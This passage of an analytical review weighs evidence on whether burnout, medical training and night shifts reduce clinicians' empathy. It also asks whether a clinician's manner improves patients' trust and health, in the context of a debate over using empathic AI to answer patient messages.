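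Howick fears a future in which AI supplies the "empathy" while exhausted people do the technical work, which he calls "exactly backward". He wants medical schools to make empathic communication central to their teaching, and health systems to cut administration, protect consultation time and treat burnout by changing the system rather than teaching resilience. He also asks researchers to measure missed diagnoses, inappropriate advice and long-term effects on the relationship between patients and clinicians.

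Howick accepts that burnout reduces empathy and is willing to use AI for administration and even for tips on sounding more empathic. He disagrees with supporters of empathic AI about which part of the job to hand over. They can reply that a hospital could use empathic AI and pursue reform, and that a model could answer tonight's messages while reform takes years. However, a hospital that can buy warm wording cheaply has less reason to pay for reform. Howick's case also depends on whether his remedies work, and both training and burnout programmes have been tested in trials.

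### What empathy training achieves

Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations*, reviewed 111 randomised trials of empathy training for physicians and medical students, with 11,111 participants. On average, training raised empathy scores by half a standard deviation (an SMD of 0.50), a moderate effect. The size of the effect depended heavily on who rated the empathy. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

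| Who judged empathy | Studies | SMD |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observers, or a test of ability | 72 | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.83) |
| Patients or others who dealt with the physician | 23 | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) |
| The physicians or students themselves | 10 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.33) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.67 puts the average trained physician above about 75% of untrained ones, and an SMD of 0.24 above about 59%. The rows come mostly from different trials, so the comparison is rough. Ngo and colleagues suggest that observers look for the same behaviours that the courses teach, a form of "teaching to the test". Lantos argues similarly that AI scores well because ratings mostly capture tone and phrasing. If so, that is a reason to discount the 0.67 as well as a chatbot's high scores.

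The effect also varied widely between trials, and Ngo and colleagues found signs of publication bias. In-person group courses had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.21 for online or independent ones. Courses with more sessions were not clearly more effective, which is encouraging for hospitals with little time.

Most of the trials had no follow-up, so these figures largely describe the period soon after training. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care* (Serna-Menor, Hervás-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 controlled studies of practising clinicians and found few that measured longer-term effects. In a trial funded by Cancer Research UK, training improved several behaviours in real consultations. Some of these improvements lasted a year, but clinicians' expressions of empathy had declined by then. In another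 study, patients on wards whose nurses had received training were more satisfied at three months but not at six. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* cites a trial in Ethiopian treatment centres in which effects of 0.55 to 0.60 persisted over three months, but adds that gains often fade without reinforcement.

In this review too, patients noticed less change than observers did. One course improved most of the trust-building behaviours it taught without clearly improving patients' overall trust. Serna-Menor and colleagues judged only 3 of the 19 individually randomised trials to be at low risk of bias.

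Lantos argues that extra courses have mostly failed because they don't change the working environment that erodes what they teach. The trials contradict him in the short term, because they show that courses do change how clinicians communicate. But he would expect those skills to fade once clinicians return to the ward.

*Talking in primary care (TIP)* describes the plan for a trial in British general practice that should provide better evidence on patients. Researchers randomly assign surgeries to receive a brief online course in empathy and realistic optimism either immediately or at the end of the trial. They aim to recruit 1,680 patients and follow them for six months, with pain and patients' ability to cope with their health as the main outcomes.

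### What changing the workplace achieves

There is much less evidence on Howick's demand for systemic change. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers*, a 2026 review, found only 10 studies of organisational measures, 6 of them randomised trials. The two most rigorous studies had null results.

*Futureproofing the healthcare workforce in Europe* cites two Cochrane reviews, one of resilience training (44 randomised trials) and one of stress reduction (117 randomised trials). Resilience training reduced stress and depression but had no effect on anxiety or wellbeing. Stress-reduction programmes worked in the short and medium term. Both reviews rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Mindfulness training had a medium effect on stress (r = 0.34) across seven studies, though publication bias was suspected, and two studies of nurses found no significant improvement in burnout.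 Most studies of individual programmes in the 2026 review followed staff for one to six months.

So the measures Howick considers second best have more evidence behind them than those he wants, partly because researchers can randomise nurses to a mindfulness course far more easily than hospitals to a new staffing level. The word "organisational" can also be misleading. *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* (2026) covers 11 articles from various occupations, and the programmes include team meetings, workshops on motivation and online lessons about stress. A workshop's failure to reduce burnout is not evidence about the effect of halving doctors' paperwork.

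Even if a programme lowered clinicians' burnout scores, Howick's argument would still have a gap, because lower scores do not show that clinicians write more warmly or that patients notice.

### Facts that could settle the dispute

Howick and the supporters of empathic AI both assume that burned-out clinicians show patients less empathy. Both arguments would be much weaker if these clinicians rated their own empathy lower but showed patients just as much.

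Montemayor and colleagues agree with supporters of AI that a warmer manner improves patients' health, but they disagree about whether it still does so when patients know a machine wrote the words. Researchers could test this by giving patients the same reply under a physician's name and under an AI's, then comparing how much patients disclose and whether they take their medicine. Perry predicts that knowing an AI is involved will reduce the value of its empathy, while Tagesson and Stenseke expect this reduction to shrink as attitudes change and the technology improves.

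For Howick, much depends on whether warm replies from AI hide errors, and on whether clinicians who save time with AI spend it with patients or on more messages. The case for AI also depends on models being as consistent in tone as its supporters assume.

Such findings have little bearing on Kreitmair's argument, because she would call most conversations between patients and chatbots inadequate even if the patients did well. She makes an exception for transactions, such as booking an appointment, in which neither side expects recognition. It would therefore help to know how many patient portal messages patients themselves see as transactions of this kind.

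## Does clinicians' empathy fall with burnout and tiredness?

Howick and the supporters of empathic AI blame strain for lost empathy. That strain can be burnout that builds up over years, the prolonged stress of medical training, or a single night with little sleep. Researchers have looked for a loss of empathy in all three, but most asked clinicians or students to rate their own empathy, which is only indirect evidence of what patients see or read.

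### Burnout

Wilkinson, Whittington and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the relationship between burnout and empathy in healthcare professionals*, reviewed ten studies of doctors and nurses that used the Maslach Burnout Inventory and an empathy questionnaire. In eight of them, people with more burnout reported less empathy. One study, of 124 staff in American emergency services, instead found that more empathic staff felt more exhausted (r = 0.40). The remaining study covered only 25 Japanese nurses and had mixed results.

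The correlations are weaker than the count of eight out of ten suggests. Among 267 doctors and nurses in Spanish general practice, empathy and overall burnout correlated at −0.2, so one accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other. Wilkinson and colleagues also counted as negative a study of 79 American nurses and mental health workers, in which empathy correlated at −0.15 with depersonalisation and barely at all with exhaustion.

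Cairns, Isham and Zachariae (2024), in *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students*, pooled 21 studies of 27,129 students and found a correlation of −0.15. They write that when students' empathy is high, burnout is "highly likely to be low", which is much too strong. If both scores follow bell curves, a student with above-average empathy has about a 55% chance of below-average burnout, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Results varied so much between studies that Cairns and colleagues would expect the correlation in a new study to fall anywhere from −0.39 to 0.11.

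They then separated cognitive empathy (understanding other people) from affective empathy (responding emotionally to them). The table shows how each correlated with the three parts of burnout.

| Type of empathy | Exhaustion | Depersonalisation | Sense of accomplishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures together | −0.08 | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Cognitive | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Affective | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.10 |

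None of the figures for affective empathy differs significantly from zero. Similarly, in a study of 178 Korean nurses in the Wilkinson review, nurses who reported understanding patients better also reported less depersonalisation (r = −0.36), but emotional empathy had almost no relationship with any part of burnout.

Exhaustion has the weakest link with empathy in every row, although it is the part of burnout closest to the everyday idea that worn-out doctors stop caring. In a further analysis, Cairns and colleagues compared how well the data fitted a link and no link, and the result for exhaustion leaned towards no link. They also cite a review of doctors and nurses in which exhaustion had no clear relationship with either kind of empathy. They suggest that workload and lack of sleep may matter more for exhaustion than empathy does.

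The link with depersonalisation is stronger, but partly because depersonalisation and low empathy have overlapping definitions. A nurse who reports feeling detached from patients on one questionnaire is unlikely to report seeing the world through their eyes on the next. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if burnout had no effect on how nurses treated patients.

### Which comes first

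Burnout may reduce empathy, as Howick believes. An exhausted nurse has little attention for a patient's fears, and some detachment may make the next shift bearable. Figley's model reverses cause and effect, with empathy for suffering people leading to burnout. Empathy might also protect clinicians from burnout. Cairns and colleagues suggest that students who understand their patients can recommend care that suits them, win their trust and feel competent.

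Thirioux and colleagues try to reconcile these views by distinguishing empathy from sympathy. They hypothesize that empathy protects physicians from burnout and that sympathy leads to it. They base this hypothesis on philosophy and on brain research about how people take another person's perspective.

A negative correlation fits Figley's model poorly, but it fits the other two accounts equally well. A doctor who scores high on burnout and low on empathy may have cared deeply until two bad years wore her down, or she may have burned out because she never felt much connection with her patients. Or she may work on an understaffed ward that exhausts her and leaves her no time to listen, in which case neither problem caused the other. Her answers on a single day would look the same in all three cases.

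Statistical modelling does not settle whether burnout lowers empathy or low empathy leads to burnout, because researchers choose which variable to predict and the data cannot confirm their choice. Lamothe, Boujut and colleagues (2014), in *To be or not to be empathic*, used the empathy scores of 294 French general practitioners to predict their burnout, and found more burnout among those with less perspective taking and less concern for others. Other researchers have treated burnout as the cause and low empathy as the result.

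Empathy and burnout could also be linked in two opposite ways in the same people. In *Empathy as a Conditional Resource* (2026), a study of nurses, those with more empathy tended to have less burnout. But they also tended to have more moral distress about the system they worked in, meaning distress at seeing what a patient needs and being unable to provide it. More of this distress went with more burnout. If both links are real, a weak overall correlation could result from two stronger effects that partly cancel out.

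The largest survey, *Empathy in Clinical Practice* (Gleichgerrcht and Decety, 2013), questioned 7,584 physicians. Its results fit Klimecki and Singer's proposal that distress drains clinicians more than compassion does. Physicians who got satisfaction from caring for people tended to score high on concern and perspective taking. Compassion fatigue was more closely associated with personal distress and with difficulty identifying one's own emotions. This study also questioned each physician only once.

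Researchers would have to follow the same clinicians for several years to see whether burnout rises before empathy falls or after. Wilkinson and colleagues called for such studies because all ten in their review measured burnout and empathy at only one point in time. The same was true of 19 of the 21 studies in the review of students.

Even if burnout caused the whole −0.15 correlation, which is the reading most favourable to the argument for AI, the effect would be small. A student whose burnout was one standard deviation higher would have empathy 0.15 standard deviations lower, which is less than two points on the JSE. Patients seem unlikely to notice a difference of that size in a message.

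Empathy could still fall more steeply among the most burned-out people than the average suggests, and surveys may miss many of them. Only 39% of the French practitioners responded to Lamothe and colleagues' survey. Cairns and colleagues found a stronger link between empathy and burnout in studies with higher response rates, as one would expect if students who are both burned out and detached tend to ignore questionnaires. The true correlation may therefore be somewhat stronger than −0.15, though nothing in these reviews suggests that it is strong.

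### Medical training

The claim that medicine reduces empathy draws heavily on *The devil is in the third year* (Hojat and colleagues, 2009), which found that medical students' empathy fell significantly in the third year, when the curriculum shifts towards patient care. Researchers have blamed the amount students have to learn and their lack of sleep, according to *A night on call or an overnight shift does not reduce residents' empathy* (Mizobe, Kataoka and colleagues, 2019).

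Later studies have not consistently found this decline. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy, and impact of gender* (Andersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies from the following decade. Fourteen found lower empathy in later years of medical school, while the rest found higher, unchanged or mixed levels. *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviews of about 60 studies, of which 27 reported a fall, 20 no significant change and 13 a rise.

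Most of these studies compared different year groups at one time, so they cannot separate the effect of training from differences between the groups. The 13 studies that followed the same students over time are more informative, and 10 of them found a fall in empathy. The only one that found a rise lasted a year. Students' ratings of their own empathy therefore probably drop at many schools, but three recent studies raise doubts about how large the drop is and whether it has to happen.

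Keshtkar, Ward, Howick and colleagues (2024), in *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, surveyed 890 students across all five years at Leicester Medical School in England. They first compared empathy in years one and two with years three to five, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054, against the usual threshold of 0.05). They then moved the third-years into the earlier group, reasoning that these students had not yet fully started clinical work. With this grouping, the later years scored 1.82 points lower on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy (JSE) (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 3.43).

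The 1.82-point drop is 1.5% of the JSE's possible range, which runs from 20 to 140. A student would lose about as much by marking two of the 20 statements one step lower on their seven-point scales. Given the spread of scores at Leicester, the drop is an SMD of about 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the last two years is at roughly the 44th percentile of students in the first three. The gap between men and women was almost three times as large, at 5.32 points.

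Average scores do not seem to fall steadily from year to year either. From the first year to the fifth, they were 115.0, 112.0, 113.2, 110.4 and 113.6. Scores dropped by three points in the second year, before clinical work began, and the fifth-years scored higher than the second-years. But only 37% of the fifth-years answered, compared with 83% of the first-years, so the students who had lost the most interest may be missing from the last figure. Women, who tend to score higher, also made up a larger share of respondents in the later years, which would hide a little of any decline.

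Li and colleagues reported a much larger fall at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each year from 2019 to 2023, they sent students the JSE and the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which measures empathy in everyday life. Their analysis used 266 responses from 104 students who answered at least twice. Everyday empathy stayed level, but fifth-year students scored 11.57 points lower on the JSE than first-years after adjustment for age, career plans and other factors.

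Because this figure is adjusted for age, it is misleading as a description of what happens to a student, who also gets older on the way to the fifth year. In the same statistical model, students aged 20 to 22 scored 5.65 points higher than those aged 19 or under, and students aged 23 to 25 scored 12.27 points higher. For someone who starts at 18, adding the effects of age and year of study gives a fall of about 6 points if they are 22 in the fifth year, but a rise of 0.7 points if they are 23. A one-year difference in age cannot plausibly matter that much. Age and year of study rise together, so a sample of 104 students gives the model little basis for separating their effects.

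In *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025) followed one class at the University of Navarra in Spain through a six-year degree that included workshops and written reflections on empathy and professionalism. Among the 90 students who answered at both the beginning and the end, self-rated empathy on the JSE rose by 7.23 points, about four times the size of the drop at Leicester.

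Díez and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much of the increase came from the workshops. About two points of it came during the third year, before the workshops started. Attrition is also a problem, since only 61 of the 169 students who began the study completed the JSE all four times, and those who did were more conscientious than the others. Even so, the result is evidence that meeting patients doesn't inevitably lower empathy.

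All of these studies used year of training as a stand-in for strain and did not record how tired or overworked each student was. A fifth-year student differs from a first-year in age, knowledge and experience of illness as well as in fatigue. Even if training causes a fall of one or two points, that is little help in predicting how a physician with 20 years in practice will answer patients' messages on a given night.

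### A night on duty

Studies of single shifts test more directly whether doctors lose empathy as they tire. Mizobe and colleagues recruited 260 residents (doctors in training after medical school) at five Japanese hospitals. They randomly assigned half to complete the JSE before a night on duty and then, eight weeks later, after another night on duty. The other half did so in the reverse order.

At the first measurement, the median score was 110 among residents who had not started their night shift and 108 among those who had just finished. Eight weeks later, it was 105 in both groups. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference, and Mizobe and colleagues had planned a study large enough to detect a 5-point gap.

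However, residents were less likely to answer after a night's work. Of the 229 who returned at least one usable questionnaire, 94% did so before a night and 79% after one. Mizobe and colleagues acknowledge that those with the least empathy left may not have made the effort. By a rough calculation that treats the medians as averages, the 34 missing responses would have had to average about 82 to hide a 5-point fall. The middle half of the residents who answered after a night scored between roughly 97 and 118. The missing responses could easily hide a small fall, but probably not one of 5 points.

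The researchers did not measure how long anyone slept. They asked about only one night, so they could not detect the effect of several bad nights in a row. They also wonder whether a Japanese ideal of preserving harmony despite fatigue helped residents stay empathetic, though it may equally have led residents to give the expected answers.

Fowler and Ellis (2019), in *The Effect of 12 Hour Shifts, Time of Day, and Sleepiness*, tested 30 first-year American medical students before and after they worked 12 hours as emergency medical technicians. The shift had no effect on empathy scores, which averaged 35.2 before a night shift and 35.0 after it. Sleepier students reported less empathy (r = −0.48), but the sample was small and the study did not control how sleepy each student was, so this could reflect differences between the students more than an effect of lost sleep. Fowler and Ellis write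 in their summary that sleepiness from the shifts reduced empathy, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

The best evidence that a night's work affects doctors comes from *Physicians prescribe fewer analgesics during night shifts than day shifts* (Choshen-Hillel, Sadras and colleagues, 2022). Perry, the critic of AI empathy, was one of the senior researchers. The team tested 67 residents at a Jerusalem hospital between 8 and 10 in the morning. Thirty-six were near the end of a 26-hour shift and had slept about three hours. The other 31 had slept about six hours and were starting work after three days without a night shift.

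The residents rated how strongly they reacted to pictures of a hand or foot in a painful situation. Those coming off a night shift averaged 6.0 and the fresh ones 6.8, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.55. They also read about a woman who had rated her headache 9 out of 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the tired residents rated her pain at 70 and the fresh residents at 81.

When the residents watched people tell emotional stories and judged from moment to moment how the speakers had felt, the tired group was about as accurate as the fresh group. Tired residents judged a man's backache to be slightly milder and were a little less inclined to prescribe painkillers in either case, but chance could explain these differences. The paper does not describe randomly assigning residents to the two groups, although the groups were similar in age, sex and burnout.

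Choshen-Hillel and colleagues then examined 13,482 discharge notes for patients who came to emergency departments in pain. The table shows how many went home with a painkiller prescription.

| Discharge notes | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, first set (5,000) | 50% | 39% |
| Jerusalem, second set (4,157) | 43% | 34% |
| Missouri (4,325) | 28% | 24% |

In the first set, day and night patients reported the same average pain, 6.7 out of 10. Doctors prescribed other kinds of medicine about equally often at both times, so they were not writing fewer prescriptions of every kind at night. Differences between the patients, doctors and departments explained part of the gap, but after the researchers adjusted for these, a patient's odds of getting a painkiller were still 21% lower at night.

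The records do not measure empathy, however. They also leave out medicines given in the department, so a doctor who had already treated the pain well would look the same as one who had ignored it. Senior doctors in Jerusalem worked mostly by day, and adjusting for doctors' age and sex may not fully account for that. Doctors were especially reluctant to prescribe opioids at night, which will have left some patients in needless pain but may have spared others the risk of addiction. Together, the experiment and the records make reduced sensitivity to pain a plausible explanation for the gap in prescriptions, but they don't prove it.

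### Attitudes, reactions and behaviour

Mizobe and colleagues found no change after a night on duty, but Choshen-Hillel and colleagues found several changes. This may be because doctors' attitudes stay the same while their behaviour changes, and the JSE measures only attitudes. For example, a resident may still believe after a night shift that understanding patients is important, yet underestimate how much the next patient's headache hurts.

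Studies of medical students confirm that self-ratings of empathy can miss what other people see. Andersen and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which third-year students rated their own empathy lower than second-years did, but observers in a practical examination rated the third-years higher. In an earlier study at Navarra, actors playing patients gave better CARE scores to students who had taken the professionalism programme than to an earlier class that had not, though the two classes rated themselves about the same. In both studies, students behaved better than their self-ratings suggested, whereas the explanation for the night-shift results requires tired doctors to behave worse than they think they do.

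The Jerusalem experiment only partly fits the explanation. The residents also rated their own reactions to the painful pictures, yet these ratings fell. Their ability to read other people's feelings, which the researchers tested directly, showed no clear change. It might be better to separate general attitudes, which one night hardly affects, from a doctor's immediate reaction to a particular person in pain. To check this, researchers would need to give the JSE to tired doctors and observe the same doctors with patients, and neither team did both.

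Doctors' decisions also may not reflect their burnout or low empathy. *Association between Sick Leave Prescribing Practices and Physician Burnout and Empathy* (Yuguero Torres, Esquerda Aresté and colleagues, 2015) compared the questionnaires of 108 Spanish general practitioners with records of the sick leave they had granted. In the most empathic group, 72% of doctors had low burnout, compared with 36% in the least empathic group. But neither burnout nor empathy was significantly linked to how many patients got sick leave or for how long.

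Only seven of these doctors had high burnout, so the study could have missed a real difference. Sick leave is also a poor measure of empathy, since a doctor may grant it out of kindness or to end an awkward appointment. Painkiller prescribing has the same problem to a lesser extent, because a doctor can prescribe generously without looking up from the screen or warmly explain why a patient should not take an opioid.

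### Empathy as effort

People who can empathise may still prefer not to. Cameron, who supports empathic AI, and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the empathy selection task, in which people choose between empathising with someone and doing something that doesn't require empathy. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that these experiments showed people often avoid empathising when they see it as burdensome, for example because it takes mental effort.

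This gives the argument about fatigue a plausible mechanism. If empathy takes effort, a physician with forty messages to answer has a reason to use less of it, and might send the woman with the "incomplete" mammogram two correct lines without thinking about how she will read them. On this account, the physician could still empathise with the one patient who seemed desperate. But the experiments show that people avoid empathy when they are free to choose, not that they become worse at it with repetition. A preference for easier tasks could be just as strong at nine in the morning as at nine at night.

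Lay volunteers may also be a poor guide to clinicians. Gleichgerrcht and Decety describe brain-imaging research in which physicians responded differently from other people to the sight of someone in pain. Doctors who see pain every day may have learned to control their emotional reaction. That control could make it less tiring to stay attentive, but it could also make it easier to overlook what the patient is going through. Unlike volunteers looking at strangers in a laboratory, doctors also have practised phrases and routines for breaking bad news, and a duty to respond whether they feel like it or not.

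### How far the first premise holds

The argument for AI assumes that clinicians express less empathy under strain. The evidence makes this plausible for doctors at the end of a very long night, who may react less strongly to a patient's pain and judge it to be milder. The evidence is much weaker for burnout, where the correlations with empathy are small and causation could run either way. It is also much weaker for medical training, where self-rated empathy falls at some schools and rises at others.

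The evidence that tiredness reduces empathy is weakest for the situation that supporters of AI usually have in mind, a physician working through messages at the end of a normal day. In the Jerusalem records, doctors were no less likely to prescribe painkillers late in the day than in the morning. Prescribing declined as the night went on in the first set of records, but not in the second. This is some evidence against a steady loss of sensitivity from one patient to the next, although prescriptions don't measure a doctor's tone in speech or writing.

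Very little of this research measured expressed empathy. Cairns and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, only one of which covered empathic behaviour, and recommend that future work include patients' ratings.

Hospitals could test more directly whether physicians' empathy falls with tiredness, because patient portals record when each message is sent. Researchers could take replies that the same physicians wrote at the start and end of a session, or before and after a run of night shifts, remove the times, and ask patients to rate their warmth. They would need to compare replies to similar questions and account for length, since a physician who is short of time may write briefly without being tired. If patients rated the replies equally warm, a hospital could no longer justify buying AI on the grounds that its physicians become less empathetic as they tire.

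## Does a clinician's manner change trust and health?

Even if tired clinicians write more curtly, this matters only if curt replies harm patients. Supporters and some critics of empathic AI assume they do. Patients tend to be more satisfied with clinicians who seem to care about them, but the evidence that they also become healthier is much weaker. In randomised trials the average benefit is small, and a large recent trial of empathy training found no benefit.

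### Routes from manner to health

Halpern and her coauthors argue that patients tell an empathic doctor more and follow the doctor's advice more closely (adherence). Howick, in *A Dose Of Empathy Is All Some Patients Need*, expects fuller disclosure to lead to better diagnoses. Howick adds that a reassuring doctor lowers stress, and that relaxation reduces pain and anxiety. A positive message can also prompt the patient's brain to release endorphins, the body's own painkillers.

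These routes would produce different results. Endorphins might ease a sore knee within an hour but would not lower blood sugar. Better adherence to treatment would work more slowly, and could lower blood sugar over several months. If a clinician's manner works mainly through patients' expectations, it should change how much pain they report but have little effect on laboratory results.

### What clinicians did differently

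*The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) divides a clinician's manner into emotional care, such as warmth and respect, and cognitive care, such as explaining an illness and what to expect from treatment. The review accepted trials in which clinicians changed how they behaved, for instance by sitting down, making eye contact or not interrupting. Communication courses often teach clinicians to ask open questions, find out what the patient fears, and check that the patient has understood.

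Other trials tested positive messages about treatment. *Positive messages in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Lyness and Albury, 2020) analysed the messages in 22 trials. In 18 of them, clinicians suggested a specific effect. For example, a physiotherapist might say that an exercise should ease a patient's knee pain within a fortnight. In 15 of the 22, clinicians tailored the message to the individual patient.

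Researchers have rarely tested a clinician's warmth separately from the information the clinician gives. According to *Healing in a Social Context*, Di Blasi and colleagues reviewed 25 trials in 2001 and found none that changed emotional care alone and four that changed it together with information. Patients did better with practitioners who were friendly and reassuring than with those who were formal or uncertain, but most of the 25 trials were of poor quality.

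The warmer of the two mammogram replies has the same problem, because it also gave the woman more information. If she slept better that weekend, the facts may have helped her more than the sympathy.

### Doctors whose patients do better

Some of the best-known studies concern diabetes. In 2011, Hojat and colleagues compared the records of 891 patients with their doctors' scores on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy (JSE). The doctors were 29 American family physicians. Among patients whose doctor scored high, 56% had good control of their blood sugar, compared with 40% of those whose doctor scored low. The figures for good control of LDL cholesterol were 59% and 44%.

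Del Canale and colleagues (2012) ran a larger study in Parma, Italy, with 20,961 patients and 242 doctors. In one year, 4.0 in every 1,000 patients of doctors with high empathy scores went into hospital with an acute complication such as a diabetic coma, compared with 7.1 for doctors with middling scores and 6.5 for those with low scores. The lower rate is worthwhile if it is real, but the difference is only about three patients in a thousand, and the least empathic doctors did not have the worst results.

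Both studies used blood tests, which is a strength because a patient's opinion of her doctor cannot distort the results. But the doctors rated their own empathy, and research has found no correlation between such ratings and patients' ratings of the same doctors, so the high scorers may not have seemed warmer to their patients. Their patients may have done better because these doctors were more conscientious or better organised, or because the patients had milder disease. The American study also included only 29 doctors, so a few unusually good doctors could account for much of the gap.

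In *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024) followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year. At the start, each patient rated their doctor's empathy on the CARE measure. About 77% gave a score of at least 30 out of 50, which the researchers classed as "very empathic". After the researchers adjusted for education, smoking, other illnesses, treatment and several other factors, these patients rated their pain at 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7 among patients who gave lower scores. The first group also reported less disability, fatigue, anxiety and depression.

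Patients with kinder doctors were in less pain when they joined the study, and the gap stayed about the same during the year. Their doctors' manner may have helped them before the study began, or people in less pain may think better of their doctors. Licciardone and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the second explanation. Depression could also affect how patients rate both their pain and their doctors, and 62% of patients with less empathic doctors had a history of it, compared with 55% of the others. *Empathy is not so perfect!* cites a study in which patients' ratings of a physician's empathy predicted how long a cold lasted and how bad it was. Those ratings have the same weakness if patients who already feel better rate their doctors more generously.

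Licciardone and colleagues also found that empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. This comparison is misleading. Patients taking opioids reported more pain than other patients, probably because doctors prescribe opioids to people in severe pain. That difference alone doesn't show that opioids make pain worse, and the association between empathy and good outcomes doesn't by itself show that empathy caused them.

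When they compared only the lowest-rated doctors, those who scored below 20, with all the rest, the differences between their patients grew. For fatigue, the adjusted gap rose from 0.30 to 0.46 standard deviations. If a doctor's manner causes these differences, patients gain most from avoiding a very cold doctor and much less from swapping a pleasant one for an exceptionally warm one. An AI system that was consistently decent could then help patients more than one that wrote beautifully but less consistently.

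### What happened in randomised trials

Randomised trials assign patients to warmer or less warm clinicians by chance, so healthier or happier patients should not end up mostly in one group. Kelley and colleagues found 13 trials that measured health outcomes and kept consultations equally long in both groups. Satisfaction and adherence did not count as health outcomes. The average benefit was small, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.11 (p = 0.02). Only five trials tested the relationship alone. In the other eight, researchers added other measures, such as leaflets for patients or monthly performance reports for doctors.

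Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is even smaller, at 0.06. But a heart attack can kill, so a small reduction in heart attacks matters more than an equally small change in pain or quality-of-life scores.

Two of the 13 trials made the comparison group's care worse than usual. In one, clinicians were less empathic and talked as little as possible, and in the other they were controlling. Such trials can't show that a course improves ordinary care, but they are more relevant to the argument about fatigue, because the worry is that tired clinicians become colder than normal.

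Howick and colleagues (2018) reviewed 28 trials with about 6,000 patients. Seven of the trials compared practitioners trained to be more empathic with untrained ones. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* reports an average benefit of 0.18 in standardized mean difference (SMD; 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32), across outcomes that included pain, anxiety and satisfaction. In the pain trials, according to the University of Oxford, patients of more empathic doctors reported about half a point less pain on a ten-point scale, below the one to two points it describes as clinically relevant. Positive messages worked better, with an SMD of 0.43 for psychological outcomes, mostly pain.

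The British trial of a brief online course in empathy and realistic optimism should have strengthened this evidence. *Harnessing Placebo Effects in Primary Care*, which describes how researchers developed the course, says there was too little evidence that training practitioners affects patients' health. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 53 general practices, 233 practitioners and 1,682 patients. Practitioners spent an average of 81 minutes on the course, and about eight months later they still felt more confident about showing empathy than untrained colleagues.

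Patients with muscle or joint pain rated trained and untrained practitioners about the same, with average CARE scores of 39.2 and 39.6. Over six months, pain was 0.06 points higher in the trained practices, with a confidence interval from 0.19 points lower to 0.31 higher. Patients of trained practitioners were no more satisfied and felt no better able to cope with their health.

This is strong evidence against relying on very short courses, but weaker evidence against the idea that manner matters, because patients perceived no extra empathy and the trial therefore could not test the effect of extra empathy. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the practitioners who volunteered may already have communicated well, and that difficulty getting an appointment may have cancelled out the benefit of a pleasant ten minutes with the doctor.

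Longer training can change behaviour more. Serna-Menor and colleagues describe a 38-hour programme for Belgian radiotherapy teams. Trained staff expressed empathy to simulated patients about four times as often as untrained staff, but the effects on actual patients were less consistent.

The table converts the pooled effects into points on a pain scale from 0 to 10. Pain scores in the British trial had a standard deviation of about 2.3 at the later follow-ups, so an SMD of 0.18 corresponds to roughly 0.4 points (0.18 × 2.3). The conversion is approximate because the reviews combined pain with other outcomes.

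| Evidence | SMD | Change in pain, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Better relationship, 13 trials (Kelley and colleagues) | 0.11 | about 0.25 lower |
| More empathic practitioners, 7 trials (Howick and colleagues) | 0.18 | about 0.4 lower |
| Positive messages, 18 trials (Howick and colleagues) | 0.43 | about 1.0 lower |
| Online course, 1 trial (Bishop and colleagues) | not needed | 0.06 higher |

Only positive messages reach the one-point difference that Bishop and colleagues consider the smallest that matters to patients. Most people who write to a clinic about pain may not see an effect that large. Bishop and colleagues note that much of the evidence for larger effects comes from short-lived pain or pain that researchers induced in a laboratory. Such pain may respond more readily to a positive message than pain that has lasted for years.

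Satisfaction seems easier to improve. Researchers at the University of Leicester reviewed 14 randomised trials with 1,986 patients and concluded that greater empathy made patients more satisfied. The effect was in the same direction in every trial. However, HCPLive reports that five trials had a high risk of bias and the other nine raised some concerns.

*Genetics, Epigenetics, and the Environment* cites a much larger review of 470 studies, in which 17 of 18 randomised trials found significant benefits from greater empathy. This is compatible with small effects such as an SMD of 0.11 or 0.18, because a tally of successful trials counts a trivial benefit the same as a large one. It can also include gains in satisfaction or clinicians' performance without any improvement in patients' health.

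### Trust, adherence and complaints

Patients connect empathy with trust. In interviews for *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, people watched filmed consultations and said a kind, respectful clinician would help them trust the advice. One said of the filmed clinician, "you felt you could talk to her".

Whether trust improves health is less clear. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies with 34,817 participants. Trust correlated strongly with satisfaction (r = 0.57), but the two are nearly the same measure. The correlation was 0.14 with health behaviours such as taking medicine, 0.13 with symptoms, and −0.02, effectively zero, with objective measures such as blood pressure.

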